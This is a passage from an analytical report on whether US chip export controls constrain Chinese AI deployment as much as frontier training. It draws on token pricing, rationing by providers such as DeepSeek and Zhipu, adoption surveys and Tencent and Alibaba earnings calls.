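American companies also limited use in 2026, although export controls don't stop them from buying chips. *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026) reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic had raised prices and imposed rate limits to manage surging demand. According to Caixin, Anthropic's Claude Code subscriptions stopped covering outside tools such as OpenClaw on April 4. Wasteful agents had made fixed-price plans unprofitable, much as they strained Zhipu's coding plan.

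Rationing therefore doesn't prove that export controls caused a shortage. Chinese and US rationing have to be compared by how severe it was and how long it lasted. Anthropic changed what a subscription covered, while Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud went further and refused new sales. Prices also moved in different directions. OpenAI cut the price of some GPT-5.6 models by up to 80% at the end of July, according to a Caixin headline, two weeks before DeepSeek announced its large increase. The difference is consistent with a tighter supply of chips in China, but OpenAI was also cutting from much higher prices and competing with cheap Chinese models.

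Even without US controls, Chinese firms would still face high prices and long waits, because shortages of memory and chipmaking capacity affect all buyers. The Next Web reports that Amazon raised its prices for renting AI chips as memory ran short. TSMC makes advanced chips for NVIDIA, AMD and Google. Caixin reports that TSMC's three new plants for 3-nanometre chips will not start production until 2027 or 2028.

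Chinese internet companies would probably still get enough chips for inference. By the earlier estimates, serving the broad count of June 2026 would take about 1.2 million H800-class chips, or about 5% of the computing power Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to produce in 2026. The companies could afford that share even in a tight market. They might have to pay more than American buyers are used to, and the extra demand would make chips scarcer elsewhere.

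DeepSeek's need for revenue is a serious alternative explanation for its August prices. The company was raising money and preparing for a stock market listing (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*). Its reported annualised revenue was only $400–500 million, mostly from the API, while it had considered seeking a valuation of about 500 billion yuan (沈, 2026, *DeepSeek V4 Pro来了，但IPO前还有两场硬仗*). A company in that position has good reason to test whether customers will stay when prices rise. The need for revenue would also explain why off-peak prices rose too, which daytime crowding doesn't.

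Revenue is a less convincing explanation for Zhipu's January cap, because refusing subscribers brings in no money. Zhipu may have lost money on heavy users, but it could have raised prices first and left sales open. Instead, it limited sales in January and raised prices in February.

New models and tools can also cause temporary surges. CITIC Securities estimated that weekly token use on OpenRouter in April was seven to eight times the level a year earlier, according to Caixin. By early August, DeepSeek's V4-Flash was handling 7.22 trillion tokens a week there, according to a TechNode headline. That is about a trillion a day, more than DeepSeek's entire service processed on the day in February 2025 for which it published figures, though other companies also host V4-Flash.

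No company can install chips as quickly as users can try a new model, so some limits after a launch are normal everywhere. But a surge should become easier to handle after a few weeks or months. DeepSeek announced peak pricing in June and still used it in the autumn, which suggests a lasting shortage of chips to meet daytime demand.

### What stayed free or cheap

More than 200 million people a day use the Doubao app, which earns ByteDance less than 1 million yuan a day, mostly from shopping commissions. ifeng's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026) attributes these figures to the Chinese outlet LatePost. The revenue comes to less than 0.005 yuan per user per day. A company severely short of chips would probably not run such a large service for so little revenue, unless ordinary chat used only a small part of its capacity.

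A rough calculation suggests this is the case. If 200 million people each asked ten everyday questions of about 1,000 tokens per day, they would use 2 trillion tokens daily, or about 1% of what Doubao's models process. At DeepSeek's early-2025 efficiency, serving them would take fewer than 5,000 H800-class chips. Long conversations, images and step-by-step reasoning would require more chips, but even ten times as many tokens would need fewer than 50,000.

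A busy coding agent can use as many tokens in a day as 700 such users. Even with caching, it can take as much chip time as a large group of people chatting, so a company short of chips has good reason to limit coding plans first. Free users have faced some rationing too. ByteDance sometimes restricted access to Doubao, according to Caixin.

DeepSeek's API also remained cheap by international standards. Even at August's peak prices, V4-Pro cost $3.96 per million output tokens, while Anthropic charged $50 for Claude Fable 5. Prices per token can exaggerate the difference because some models need more tokens to finish a task. 沈 cites a US government evaluation that measured the cost of completing each task and found V4-Pro's preview version 53% cheaper on some tests and 41% more expensive on others.

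Low prices are also compatible with a shortage, because a company can charge little and ration by quotas, slower responses or sold-out plans. The shortage slowed some kinds of growth, but total use kept rising while companies imposed these limits. Doubao's daily token use, for example, nearly tripled between December 2025 and June 2026.

### How to isolate the effect of export controls

The most useful evidence would be the rental price of the same chip inside and outside China at the same time. A worldwide shortage raises both prices. If an H100 cost much more to rent in Shanghai than in Singapore, after allowing for differences in electricity, taxes and contract terms, the gap would measure how much scarcer chips are in China.

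Purchase prices give a rough idea of the gap. In October, the mainland asking price for a server with eight H200s was about $880,000, roughly two to two and a half times the average server value in the Indonesian and Malaysian trade data that Nanos and colleagues examined. But those data cover various machines and record customs values, which can be well below what a seller asks in a tight market.

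Even a perfect price comparison between the US and mainland China would combine the effects of two governments' policies. Prices in Hong Kong, where Beijing has kept about 600,000 H200s that the US allowed Chinese firms to buy, could help separate them. The price gap between the US and Hong Kong would mostly reflect American controls, and the gap between Hong Kong and the mainland would mostly reflect Chinese ones. This method would work only if firms could sell or rent out the chips in Hong Kong freely enough to establish a market price.

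Prices for running the same model are easier to find. Companies outside China can run the open-weight V4.1-Flash on whatever chips they like. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page on the price tracker ModelIndex.ai, lists offers from October 18, the day after DeepSeek released the updated version. Franzen's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (2026) gives DeepSeek's own dollar prices.

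| Provider | New input (dollars per million tokens) | Output (dollars per million tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, peak | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek, off-peak | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Relace | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| InferenceNet | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| DeepInfra, flexible service | 0.078 | 0.235 |

The three other providers are American, and none charged more for output than DeepSeek did off-peak. At peak hours, DeepSeek charged at least twice as much as they did. Better access to chips could explain part of the difference, but these companies also didn't pay to develop the model, and they compete mainly on price. DeepInfra's flexible service was available only 94.6% of the time, so it isn't quite the same product.

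A price comparison with hosts inside China would be more informative, since they also run the model without having paid to develop it. If the US rule on remote access causes Chinese firms to lose rented capacity abroad after February 17, 2027, and they move that work home, prices for the same open models should rise at Chinese hosts relative to American ones. If the prices move together instead, the controls probably matter less than worldwide supply and demand.

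## Is computing power what limits AI use by Chinese firms and households?

Computing power is not the main limit on AI use for most Chinese households and firms. Anyone with a phone can use a free chatbot, and firms struggle more often with data, skills and poor returns. Computing power matters much more to the minority who run many agents, generate video or want the largest models.

### The AI Plus targets

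In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published AI Plus, a plan to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) sets targets for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents of above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030.

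The target sentence doesn't specify what the 70% is a share of, and the Chinese original is even vaguer because it adds "and other applications" after devices and agents. If a phone with a built-in assistant counts, China could get much of the way to 70% as people replace their old phones.

The computing power needed to meet the target depends on what people do with these tools. If the target means 70% of the population, it covers about 980 million people. They would use about 10 trillion tokens a day if each asked ten everyday questions, which is 2% of the broad national count for June 2026. If each instead ran a coding agent all day, they would use 14 times the broad count.

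### Household use is wide but shallow

More than 700 million people, over half the population, were using generative AI by mid-2026, according to 央视新闻's *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布* (2026), a state television report on a study by the internet registry CNNIC. CNNIC's *第57次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026), based on a telephone survey of people aged six and over, defines users broadly, as anyone who has used a generative AI product in the past six months.

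By that definition, the share of the population using AI rose from 17.7% in December 2024 to 42.8% a year later. The rationing of early 2026 didn't visibly slow growth. China gained about 88 million users in the second half of 2025 and at least 98 million in the first half of 2026.

Regular use is harder to measure. *AI adoption common in schools, survey finds* (Zou, 2026) reports on a mid-2025 survey of more than 8,500 pupils. Over 60% had used AI, but only about one in five used it regularly. S&P Global (2026) found more frequent use in a survey of consumers in China, India and South Korea, where only a small percentage of AI users opened the tools once a month or less. The surveys covered different groups about a year apart, so they don't necessarily conflict.

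Even frequent users don't spend long with AI. In December 2025, people who used AI companies' own apps spent an average of 143 minutes in them, or less than five minutes a day. By comparison, internet users were online for 32.5 hours a week. About a third of AI users had it prepare work summaries, meeting minutes or slides. Another use was code, at 10.8% or about 65 million people, but that figure includes students who asked for help with a single script.

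Many people who don't use AI face obstacles that more chips wouldn't remove. At the end of 2025, 279 million people in China were not online. When CNNIC asked those aged six and over why, 48% said they didn't know how to use a computer or the internet, and 30% cited limited literacy. Among internet users aged 60 or over, only about 18% had tried AI.

In the United States, 54.6% of working-age adults used generative AI in 2025. The Chinese figure of 42.8% is a share of the whole population, including small children and the very old. The two figures therefore don't show which country is ahead, although China Innovation Watch argues from them that China is behind.

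### What counts as adoption by a firm

The September CNNIC study found that over 30% of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (those "above designated size") had adopted AI by June 2026. Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026) also gives a figure of over 30%, citing an industry ministry official, but for "major large and medium-sized enterprises". Both figures leave out most of the country's 65 million small and medium-sized firms, nearly three quarters of which are micro-enterprises.

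CNNIC also cites a much higher figure from the research firm IDC, which found that the share of industrial firms using large models or agents rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025. Within the same group of firms, the share using large models or agents can't exceed the share using any kind of AI, so IDC probably surveyed larger or more advanced companies.

Between 17% and 20% of US firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* gives a similar share for the European Union. These figures make it unlikely that export controls have left Chinese firms far behind in basic adoption. They don't prove that China leads, because the US and EU surveys include many more small firms than the Chinese figure does.

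Building AI into daily work takes longer than trying it. Accenture found that 88% of Chinese firms that ran AI pilots had moved past trials, up from 46% a year earlier (Zhang 2026, *As Chinese Firms Crank Up AI Adoption ROI Remains Elusive*). That figure excludes firms that never ran a pilot, and it may include firms that use AI in only one department. In a 2025 McKinsey survey cited by Caixin Global (2026), fewer than 10% of companies worldwide had deployed AI across the whole organisation.

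### Data, skills and doubtful returns

Companies mostly blame their own organisation for slow progress with AI. HKU's *AI Adoption Survey* (2026) lists old structures, a lack of talent and inconsistent implementation as the main barriers, ahead of technical problems. Zhang's *Chinese Firms Embrace AI But Find Adoption Bottleneck Is More Organizational* reports that executives from the insurer Taikang and the appliance maker Haier discussed similar difficulties in July.

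Data and engineering are the key constraints on AI use in manufacturing, according to Zhu (2026) in *China's AI growth continues, with adoption gradually shifting toward industrial applications*. A model can't learn to predict a machine's breakdowns if the factory never recorded them. China Daily (2025) reported that tight budgets and poor training also hold back firms' digital projects.

Security rules also make AI harder to adopt. *AI moving to stage of biz-scale deployment* (Li, 2026) quotes an industry view that data security and compliance have always been prerequisites for adopting AI in China. A bank or hospital may therefore have to run a model on its own machines, which costs more and requires skilled staff.

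The returns from AI are real but often modest. 魏 (2026), in *智赋制造 提质升级*, describes an official survey of 200 manufacturers in Hefei in which 44% had cut costs with AI, by an average of 7.1%. The gains are also very uneven. In PwC's *普华永道全球人工智能效能研究中国报告* (2026), a fifth of 1,217 companies worldwide earned 74% of the financial gains from AI.

The best evidence that computing power does limit AI use also comes from Accenture, which blamed weak financial results in 2026 mainly on a "Token Tax". If this means the running cost of tokens, computing power would be a serious obstacle. But returns were poor before prices rose in 2026. An earlier Accenture study found that fewer than one in ten Chinese firms turned AI into productivity or profit, according to Yicai's *Fewer Than One in 10 Chinese Firms Translate AI Adoption Into Productivity*.

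Consultancies sell advice on reorganising companies, so they have a reason to find organisational problems. The international comparison is more convincing. Firms in countries with free access to NVIDIA's chips also get stuck between pilots and full deployment, so a chip shortage can't be the main reason Chinese firms get stuck.

Surveys may still understate the role of computing power. A firm that can only afford a small model may get too many wrong answers and report poor returns from AI, although a larger model might have given good enough results.

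### Token costs beside wages

A worked example shows which uses are sensitive to token prices. It assumes that a customer-service worker costs an employer 300 yuan a day and a programmer 1,000 yuan. It uses DeepSeek's peak prices per million tokens for V4.1-Flash, which are 0.04 yuan for cached input, 2 yuan for new input and 8 yuan for output.

Suppose a customer-service worker handles 100 conversations a day, and a model that takes over this work replies ten times in each conversation. For each reply, the model reads 6,000 tokens of instructions and history, 90% of them from the cache, and writes 200 tokens. That adds up to 6.2 million tokens a day. The coding agent uses 7 million tokens, with the mix that TraceLab found.

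| Use | Token cost per day (yuan) | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer-service worker's conversations | 3.0 | Wage cost of 300 yuan | 1% |
| One coding agent | 1.1 | Programmer's cost of 1,000 yuan | 0.1% |
| 100 coding agents under one programmer | 110 | Programmer's cost of 1,000 yuan | 11% |
| Free chatbot user asking ten questions | 0.05 | Doubao's revenue of less than 0.005 yuan per user | Over 10 times |

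Even if token prices rose tenfold, tokens for the service desk would cost only 10% of the wage cost. The setup cost matters more. If connecting the model to the company's order records costs 100,000 yuan, a desk that replaces 20 workers would take more than four years to spend that much on tokens.

Token prices start to matter for coding when one programmer runs many agents. At V4-Pro's peak prices in August, 100 agents would have cost about 530 yuan a day, more than half of what the programmer costs. A firm paying that much would notice price changes and might switch to a smaller model.

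Free chatbots are also sensitive to cost, but the provider pays. The table is based on 500 input tokens and 500 output tokens per question. DeepSeek's prices may be well above ByteDance's costs, so the true gap is probably smaller. Even so, a free service with little revenue depends on its owner's willingness to cover its costs.

### Which uses need scarce chips

Much industrial AI needs no high-end chips. A fibre maker in the Hefei survey uses image recognition to find impurities and rough edges in its products. A model for such inspection can have millions of parameters instead of billions and run on a cheap processor beside the production line.

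Phones can also run small models themselves. Regulators registered seven on-device AI services in July 2026 and three more in September, according to 人民邮电报's *7亿用户之后* (2026). CNNIC cites a forecast by the carrier China Unicom that on-device models could reach 17 billion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, such a model would take up 8.5 gigabytes, a large part of a phone's memory. People have so far shown little interest in phone makers' assistants. Users spent an average of 5.7 minutes on them in December 2025.

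A National Bureau of Statistics team in Qingdao runs Qwen and DeepSeek models on local servers so that survey data never leave the office. One model reads photographs of shopping receipts that households upload. An office like this needs few chips, but nobody else can use them when they sit idle. If thousands of institutions do the same with large models, security rules will make a national chip shortage worse.

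Agents, long documents and video put far more pressure on the supply of good chips, because a single task can take a lot of tokens, memory or arithmetic.

### Vouchers and city platforms

Local governments are trying to make AI cheaper for small firms. Computing vouchers cover part of the cost of renting chips, and token vouchers cover part of the cost of calls to a finished model. Many places now offer small businesses token vouchers or token loans, according to Xinhua's *생산·유통·응용까지* (2026), a Korean-language report from December 5.

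Token vouchers suit firms that lack engineers, because the buyer doesn't have to set up a model. But vouchers don't add chips, so if data centres are already full in the afternoon, a subsidised customer takes capacity from someone else or pushes up the price. Vouchers work better when they bring customers to machines that would otherwise stand idle.

Guangdong province and the city of Hefei have built systems to do that matching by directing token requests to available capacity across places and suppliers. Beijing is also drafting a standard for grading "token factories" (data centres that sell model output), based partly on their speed and how many models they support. Common standards could help buyers avoid poor clusters, but they can't speed up slow connections between chips.

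Besides providing computing capacity, Wenzhou's platform gives firms access to more than 100 models through one service, charges by use and keeps records for compliance, 朱 (2026) reports in *绿电筑基 数智乘风*. The city wants to help small firms that find AI too expensive or too difficult to install. A shoe factory with no software staff may benefit more from the simpler set-up than from the cheaper tokens.

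### How a shortage would show itself

A chip shortage would reduce the quality and length of AI use long before it reduced the number of users. Everyday questions use so few chips that a provider would free very little capacity by turning people away.

The provider could save much more by giving its users a smaller model. It could also shorten the model's thinking, slow its answers or limit how long an agent can run. CNNIC would still count everyone affected as a user, and their employers would still report having adopted AI.

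China could therefore meet the AI Plus targets during a serious shortage of computing power. The shortage would be easier to see in how many hours of agent work a subscription buys, how often subscriptions sell out, and what share of requests goes to the largest models. It would reduce user numbers only if companies could no longer afford to keep basic chatbots free.

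## Do the controls bind deployment as tightly as frontier training?

By early December 2026, US export controls were holding back the training of new Chinese models more than the use of existing ones. But firms use many of the same chips for both, so part of any shortage in training spreads to chatbots and agents, and vice versa.

### When a limit binds

A constraint binds if loosening it slightly would change the outcome. The export controls bind a Chinese AI firm if, when allowed one more chip, the firm would buy it and use it to train a better model or give its users more or better answers. They don't bind if the chip would sit idle or never reach the firm.

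Beijing's import policy is the binding limit on H200s. It hasn't let in the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, so a US licence for one more would probably only add to that stock. For NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, which the US bars and mainland buyers pay very high prices for, the binding limit is almost certainly US export controls.

A limit can also bind loosely or tightly. Its tightness can be measured by how much one more chip would be worth to the firm, which economists call the shadow price.

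### Dividing a fixed stock between two jobs

Suppose one more chip is worth 100 − T yuan a day in training and 100 − 2S yuan a day in serving users, where T and S are the thousands of chips already doing each job. The values fall because a firm does its most useful work first. A sensible manager keeps moving chips to the job where they earn more, until the last chip is worth the same in both:

100 − T = 100 − 2S, so T = 2S

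If chips cost 20 yuan a day and nothing limited purchases, the firm would use 80,000 for training and 40,000 for serving. The table shows what happens when controls limit the firm to 60,000 chips and how other changes would then affect it.

| Situation | Training (thousand chips) | Serving (thousand chips) | Value of last training chip (yuan a day) | Value of last serving chip (yuan a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
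| No controls | 80 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Limit of 60,000 chips | 40 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Limit, minus 15,000 chips rented for training | 30 | 15 | 70 | 70 |
| Limit, and serving becomes more valuable (160 − 2S) | 20 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Limit, plus 30,000 chips that can only serve | 60 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Limit, plus 40,000 chips that can only serve | 60 | 40 | 40 | 20 |

When the firm loses 15,000 chips that it used only for training, it moves 5,000 chips from serving to make up part of the loss, so its users are worse off too. When demand for agents booms, the firm moves 20,000 chips from training to serving. As long as the firm can move chips between the two, one more chip is worth the same in either use, and in that sense the controls bind both equally.

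Chips that can only serve users change this. The first 30,000 help training more than serving, because they take over the work of 20,000 better chips, which can then be used for training. Any more help only with serving, because no better chips are left to move to training. With 40,000 serving-only chips, the firm serves its users as well as it would without controls, but it is still 20,000 chips short for training.

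Whether the controls bind deployment in China as tightly as training depends largely on how many chips can switch between the two. Some clearly can. DeepSeek moved H800s from serving to research at night in 2025, and Alibaba suspended other work in its Qwen unit in early 2026 to free computing power for models. But China also has more than a million H20s and a growing number of Huawei's 950PRs, which are much more useful for inference than for training. According to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), a researcher told Bloomberg that computing capacity inside China was split about equally between Chinese chips, legally imported chips and chips obtained by evading the controls. By that estimate, about two-thirds of the capacity is foreign, but the H20s in that share do little to relieve a shortage in training.

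### The case that training suffers more

The usual argument is that serving, unlike training, splits into small jobs. In pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, each chip works on its own share. After every step, the chips combine their corrections to the model's parameters, and normally none can continue until this is done.

If 2,048 H800s ran at 20% of their peak speed, they would take about 19 seconds to do the arithmetic for a 60-million-token training step on a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. If half of the chips were in another city, the two sites would also have to send each other about 1.3 terabytes of corrections per step, at two bytes per parameter. This would take 107 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits per second, so the chips would spend more than 80% of their time waiting. Developers can exchange corrections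 less often, but the two sites' versions of the model then diverge between exchanges, which may make the final model worse.

Serving has no such step, because users' requests are independent of each other. A provider can put one group of chips in Guizhou and another in Inner Mongolia, and if one group breaks down, the other keeps running. Wei Sun, principal AI analyst at the market research firm Counterpoint Research, told Bloomberg Technology that Chinese chips could handle some inference but that training frontier models required the most advanced processors, according to EconoTimes.

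The controls bind deployment less tightly than frontier training, but serving a large model still can't be split into jobs for single chips. DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs the memory of ten H100s just to load, and DeepSeek spread one decode group over 144 chips to run V3 efficiently. Serving therefore needs dozens or hundreds of well-connected chips in one place. That is far fewer than the thousands a training run needs, but it still rules out many of China's badly built clusters.

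The weaker chips also need HBM, which is in short supply and matters more for decode than for pre-training. The US memory controls may therefore hurt inference about as much as training.

Training on Chinese chips is also possible. One full Atlas 950 supernode, with 8,192 of Huawei's 950DT chips, would have about twice the arithmetic speed of the cluster that trained DeepSeek's V3. It is unclear whether Huawei's software can keep it running for weeks, since DeepSeek reportedly failed to complete a training run on earlier Ascend chips. According to EconoTimes, Alibaba has said it will rely on Chinese chips to train its next model. If that model is good, the case that training is uniquely exposed to the controls will be much weaker.

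A stronger reason to think that training suffers more is that frontier training is a race, while a deployed chatbot works just as well however many chips American companies buy. A firm that loses 30% of its training chips can still train the same model, but it takes about 1.4 times as long, and by then American firms have moved on. Sun expects the gap to widen over the next two years as US companies install more powerful NVIDIA chips.

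### The case that deployment suffers as much or more

Serving needs grow with every user and every new use. Serving also continues indefinitely while a training run ends, but this difference is smaller than it sounds because developers start on the next model as soon as they finish one. Tencent, for example, released four versions of its Hunyuan model between late April and early November 2026, according to 卫夕指北 (2026) in *小微日活3000万*, a columnist's account of the company's November earnings call.

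Agents are the best reason to expect the controls to constrain deployment. WorkBuddy, an agent for office work that Tencent launched in March, has more than 10 million daily users, who use over 100 trillion tokens a day, according to Tencent's results announcement. That is about 10 million tokens per user. In June, the Doubao models across all their uses, including an app with more than 200 million daily users, needed only 1.8 times as many tokens a day as WorkBuddy.

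WorkBuddy may not need a huge number of chips. If its token mix resembles that of coding agents, 100 trillion tokens a day would take about 60,000 H800-class chips on DeepSeek-V3, by the earlier estimates, but perhaps only 4,000 on V4.1-Flash. The lower figure is a theoretical minimum, and WorkBuddy also offers other developers' models, some of which may run on those developers' chips. Even so, the estimates make it believable that a surprisingly limited number of Chinese chips can now run inference very effectively, as James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, told investors.

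Some agent users value the service very highly. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said a few spend as much as 40,000 yuan a month on tokens. In the example, customers like these raise the value of the last chip used for serving, so more chips go to serving and fewer to training.

Serving also has to meet peak demand as it arises, while a training job can run overnight. Until recently, Chinese firms could also use rented chips abroad much more easily for training than for serving users at home. The US remote-access rule of November removed much of that advantage, so the main constraint has probably shifted from deployment to training.

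### Reinforcement learning falls on both sides

In reinforcement learning, training and inference are largely the same kind of work, although the comparison between them assumes otherwise. The model's many attempts at a task are inference, and the developer adjusts the parameters only after a program or another model has scored those attempts.

As a rule of thumb, training takes three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, so generating the attempts would take a quarter of the arithmetic if the developer learned from all of them. But decode uses chips much less efficiently than parameter updates do. DeepSeek's decode chips ran at about 7% of their peak in February 2025. If parameter updates run at 20% of peak, generating the attempts takes about half of the chip time, or about two thirds if the developer throws away half of the attempts.

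Those attempts can run in separate groups, on weaker chips and even in different cities. The results are mostly text, so there is little data to send back. The developer also has to send the updated model to the chips running the attempts, but 800 gigabytes, roughly the size of V4-Pro, takes only about 11 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. A developer could therefore use Ascends to produce attempts and keep its NVIDIA chips for the updates.

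This helps Chinese developers work around a shortage of the best chips, but training teams then need the same chips that run the chatbot. In the earlier example, chips that can only serve models would become useful for training again, and their value for training would move closer to their value for deployment. The more a developer relies on reinforcement learning, the less sense it makes to ask whether the controls restrict training or deployment.

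Automated research would further blur the line between deployment and frontier training. Rhodium Group describes recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build the next generation of models, as a spectrum that labs have been on for years. If agents do much of the research, running them is technically inference, but it also determines how fast frontier models improve.

### Tencent's account

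Tencent gave the clearest evidence from any firm on November 18, two days after the US announced the remote-access rule. Kok and colleagues report that Lau said on the earnings call, "It sets everyone back in China." According to 卫夕指北, Lau added that the rule would affect training and that the next version of Hunyuan might take longer. Tencent gave no date, but its main releases had come roughly every two months, so a delay would show up early in 2027.

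Mitchell's remark about inference on Chinese chips came from the same call. 卫夕指北 concludes that inference and cloud revenue are unaffected, which goes a little further than the quoted remarks. Tencent has an interest in reassuring investors about the parts of its business that earn money. Still, it had nothing to gain from admitting a delay in training, which makes the contrast between training and inference more credible.

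In November 2025, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the company had enough AI chips for its own use but that a shortage was constraining the growth of its cloud business, according to TMTPost. Tencent was evidently putting its own products first. In the second quarter of 2026, it still refused to resell computing power it had paid for in advance, although it could have made more than 30% on the deal.

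By the third quarter, Tencent was giving outside customers more computing capacity. Revenue from renting out AI chips rose by more than 30% from the previous quarter, and revenue from selling access to models more than tripled. Growth in the cloud business rose from 21% to 35%. Mitchell said that the number of tokens a fixed stock of chips could produce had risen dramatically in recent months. Tencent's new Hy4 Flash model, for instance, costs 95% less than the full Hy4.

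Tencent's decision to rent out chips suggests that they would not be worth far more to it in training Hunyuan. But the chips it rents out may be poor at training, or investors may have wanted a return on its spending. The third quarter also ended before the new rule, and Tencent has since begun to withdraw from some prepaid contracts for computing power. A drop in chip rental over the next few quarters would suggest that the training shortage had reached its cloud customers.

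Tencent's plans for Xiaowei, an assistant inside its WeChat app, illustrate mass deployment with limited computing power. Lau expects that opening it to all 1.4 billion WeChat users would cost less per quarter than Tencent's Yuanbao chatbot did earlier in the year. He admitted that Xiaowei is weaker than Meta's model, Muse, but said this was deliberate. Tencent wants to give everyone an adequate assistant first and to match Muse in 12 to 18 months, as each chip becomes able to do more. Cost could explain that choice even without export controls, but more and cheaper chips would presumably let Tencent offer a better assistant sooner.

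### Alibaba's warnings

Alibaba's evidence points more towards constraints on deployment. On November 19, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that the new US rule would affect next year's products and services and that supply was uncertain. 饶 (2026) reports in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* that Wu expects cloud revenue to grow by 30–45% next year, compared with 53% in the third quarter. Revenue next year would then be 5–15% lower than if it grew by 53%.

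That is a real but modest setback, and some slowdown would be normal for a business that has grown so fast. Alibaba's cloud customers also train models on its chips, so the forecast reflects training as well as inference. Wu kept the target of more than $100 billion in cloud revenue from outside customers by 2030, which doesn't suggest that Alibaba expects a lasting shortage.

Wu also warned that Alibaba might scale back its long-term data centre plans. The company had aimed for more than 20 gigawatts worldwide by 2032, according to Caixin. Lowering such a distant target would have little effect on users for years.

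Alibaba's figures also suggest that a growing share of its scarce capacity may have gone to outside customers. Cloud revenue from those customers rose by 64%, more than total cloud revenue, so sales to other parts of Alibaba must have grown more slowly. This is only indirect evidence, because the figures include ordinary cloud services and depend on what Alibaba charges its own divisions. Alibaba also did not necessarily deprive its own chatbot of capacity. Rising inference costs for the Qwen app contributed to a loss of 10.5 billion yuan in the division that builds and runs its AI models and apps, about three times the loss a year earlier.

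Alibaba expects the shortage to ease as T-Head, its chip design unit, increases supply in 2027 and 2028. "Domestic computing power is developing faster than we expected", Wu said, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power*. T-Head still has to compete with Huawei for chip manufacturing and memory.

### Large platforms and start-ups that rent

Start-ups will probably run short of compute first. Benjamin Ho, a strategist at the investment bank Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba were best placed because they had invested early in data centres and hardware at home. Ho considers Moonshot and MiniMax the most vulnerable, since they would have to rent from competitors. Tencent's experience in 2025 supports this view, because when chips were scarce it had enough for its own products but not for its cloud customers.

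Owning data centres doesn't completely protect a large platform from the controls. ByteDance planned to use NVIDIA chips in Malaysia that bankers are now reluctant to finance, and it has more users to serve than any start-up. The smallest firms might use few enough chips to stay below the new rule's licence threshold, but a developer of frontier models needs more than the threshold allows.

DeepSeek is also a start-up, but Sun thinks it could do better than the others because it has focused on efficient software and hardware design and already uses Huawei chips for some work. Sun considers Moonshot and Z.ai more exposed. EconoTimes cites reports that Z.ai has already delayed its next model because of the restrictions.

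A start-up's open-weight model can stay in use even if the start-up can't afford the chips to run it. Lau said WorkBuddy had become the largest customer of nearly all of China's open-weight models. If a platform runs the model itself, the start-up needs no chips for those users, though it may earn little from them. The start-up still needs chips to train its next model, so the controls threaten start-ups' training and revenue more than the use of their models.

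### The dispute over self-reliance

Analysts mostly agree that training faces the greater immediate threat, but disagree more about how long the harm will last. Ho expects both "model iteration and roll-outs" to slow significantly, and the slowdown to worsen in the coming months. Sun is more hopeful about deployment and says Chinese companies could still spread existing AI through domestic industries. The Institute for Progress is nearer to Ho's view, since it argued in 2025 that the US should also restrict chips that are good at inference.

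Training also faces pressures other than the chip controls. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that American AI companies are cracking down on tactics that Chinese developers have long used to build models. If this makes distillation harder, it will mainly slow the development of new models.

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that tighter controls speed up China's drive for self-reliance and waste a chance to keep the country dependent on American chips. Experts cited in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026), an AFP story, held a similar view, saying that the restrictions hurt in the short term but give Beijing more reason to develop its own chips. Tan Kong Yam, an economist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, thinks the lesson for China is that it can't depend on the goodwill of individual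 American executives. Lau expects the embargo to slow AI down but thinks the domestic supply chain will catch up, according to Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026).

Alibaba plans to spend heavily on expanding T-Head's production and expects most of its new AI computing power after 2027 to come from T-Head. It would have less reason to do this if it could buy all the NVIDIA chips it wanted.

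Beijing was already pursuing self-reliance when the US offered to sell H200s to China. It kept the chips out and told firms to use Chinese processors first for inference. Rhodium Group expects it to continue even if American policy remains inconsistent. Allowing more sales would therefore not necessarily make China more dependent on US chips. Incentives also can't replace missing equipment. Chinese chipmakers had a strong incentive to make HBM in 2025 but still couldn't make enough.

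Supporters of tight controls, including Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, care mostly about the frontier. Rhodium Group summarises their argument as saying that the US has a limited time to use its lead in computing power, and that it can risk slowing its own development only if China slows down too. On that view, a lead now matters more than faster Chinese self-reliance in a few years. The argument depends on how soon automated research gives the leader a decisive advantage, and Huang's side doubts that it will.

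If the controls do speed up Chinese chipmaking, deployment should benefit first, because Chinese chips are already useful for inference but have a poor record in training. Both sides could then be right for a while, with the US keeping its lead at the frontier and Chinese providers needing fewer American chips to serve their own users.

### Users in China and customers abroad

Chinese companies can serve most people in China with the models and chips they already have. American companies don't officially offer their leading chatbots in mainland China, so if the next Hunyuan is delayed by a few months, Tencent's users will wait longer for a better assistant rather than switch to ChatGPT. The exceptions are firms whose work needs the largest models or many agents, which may have no suitable model if Chinese companies can't serve them.

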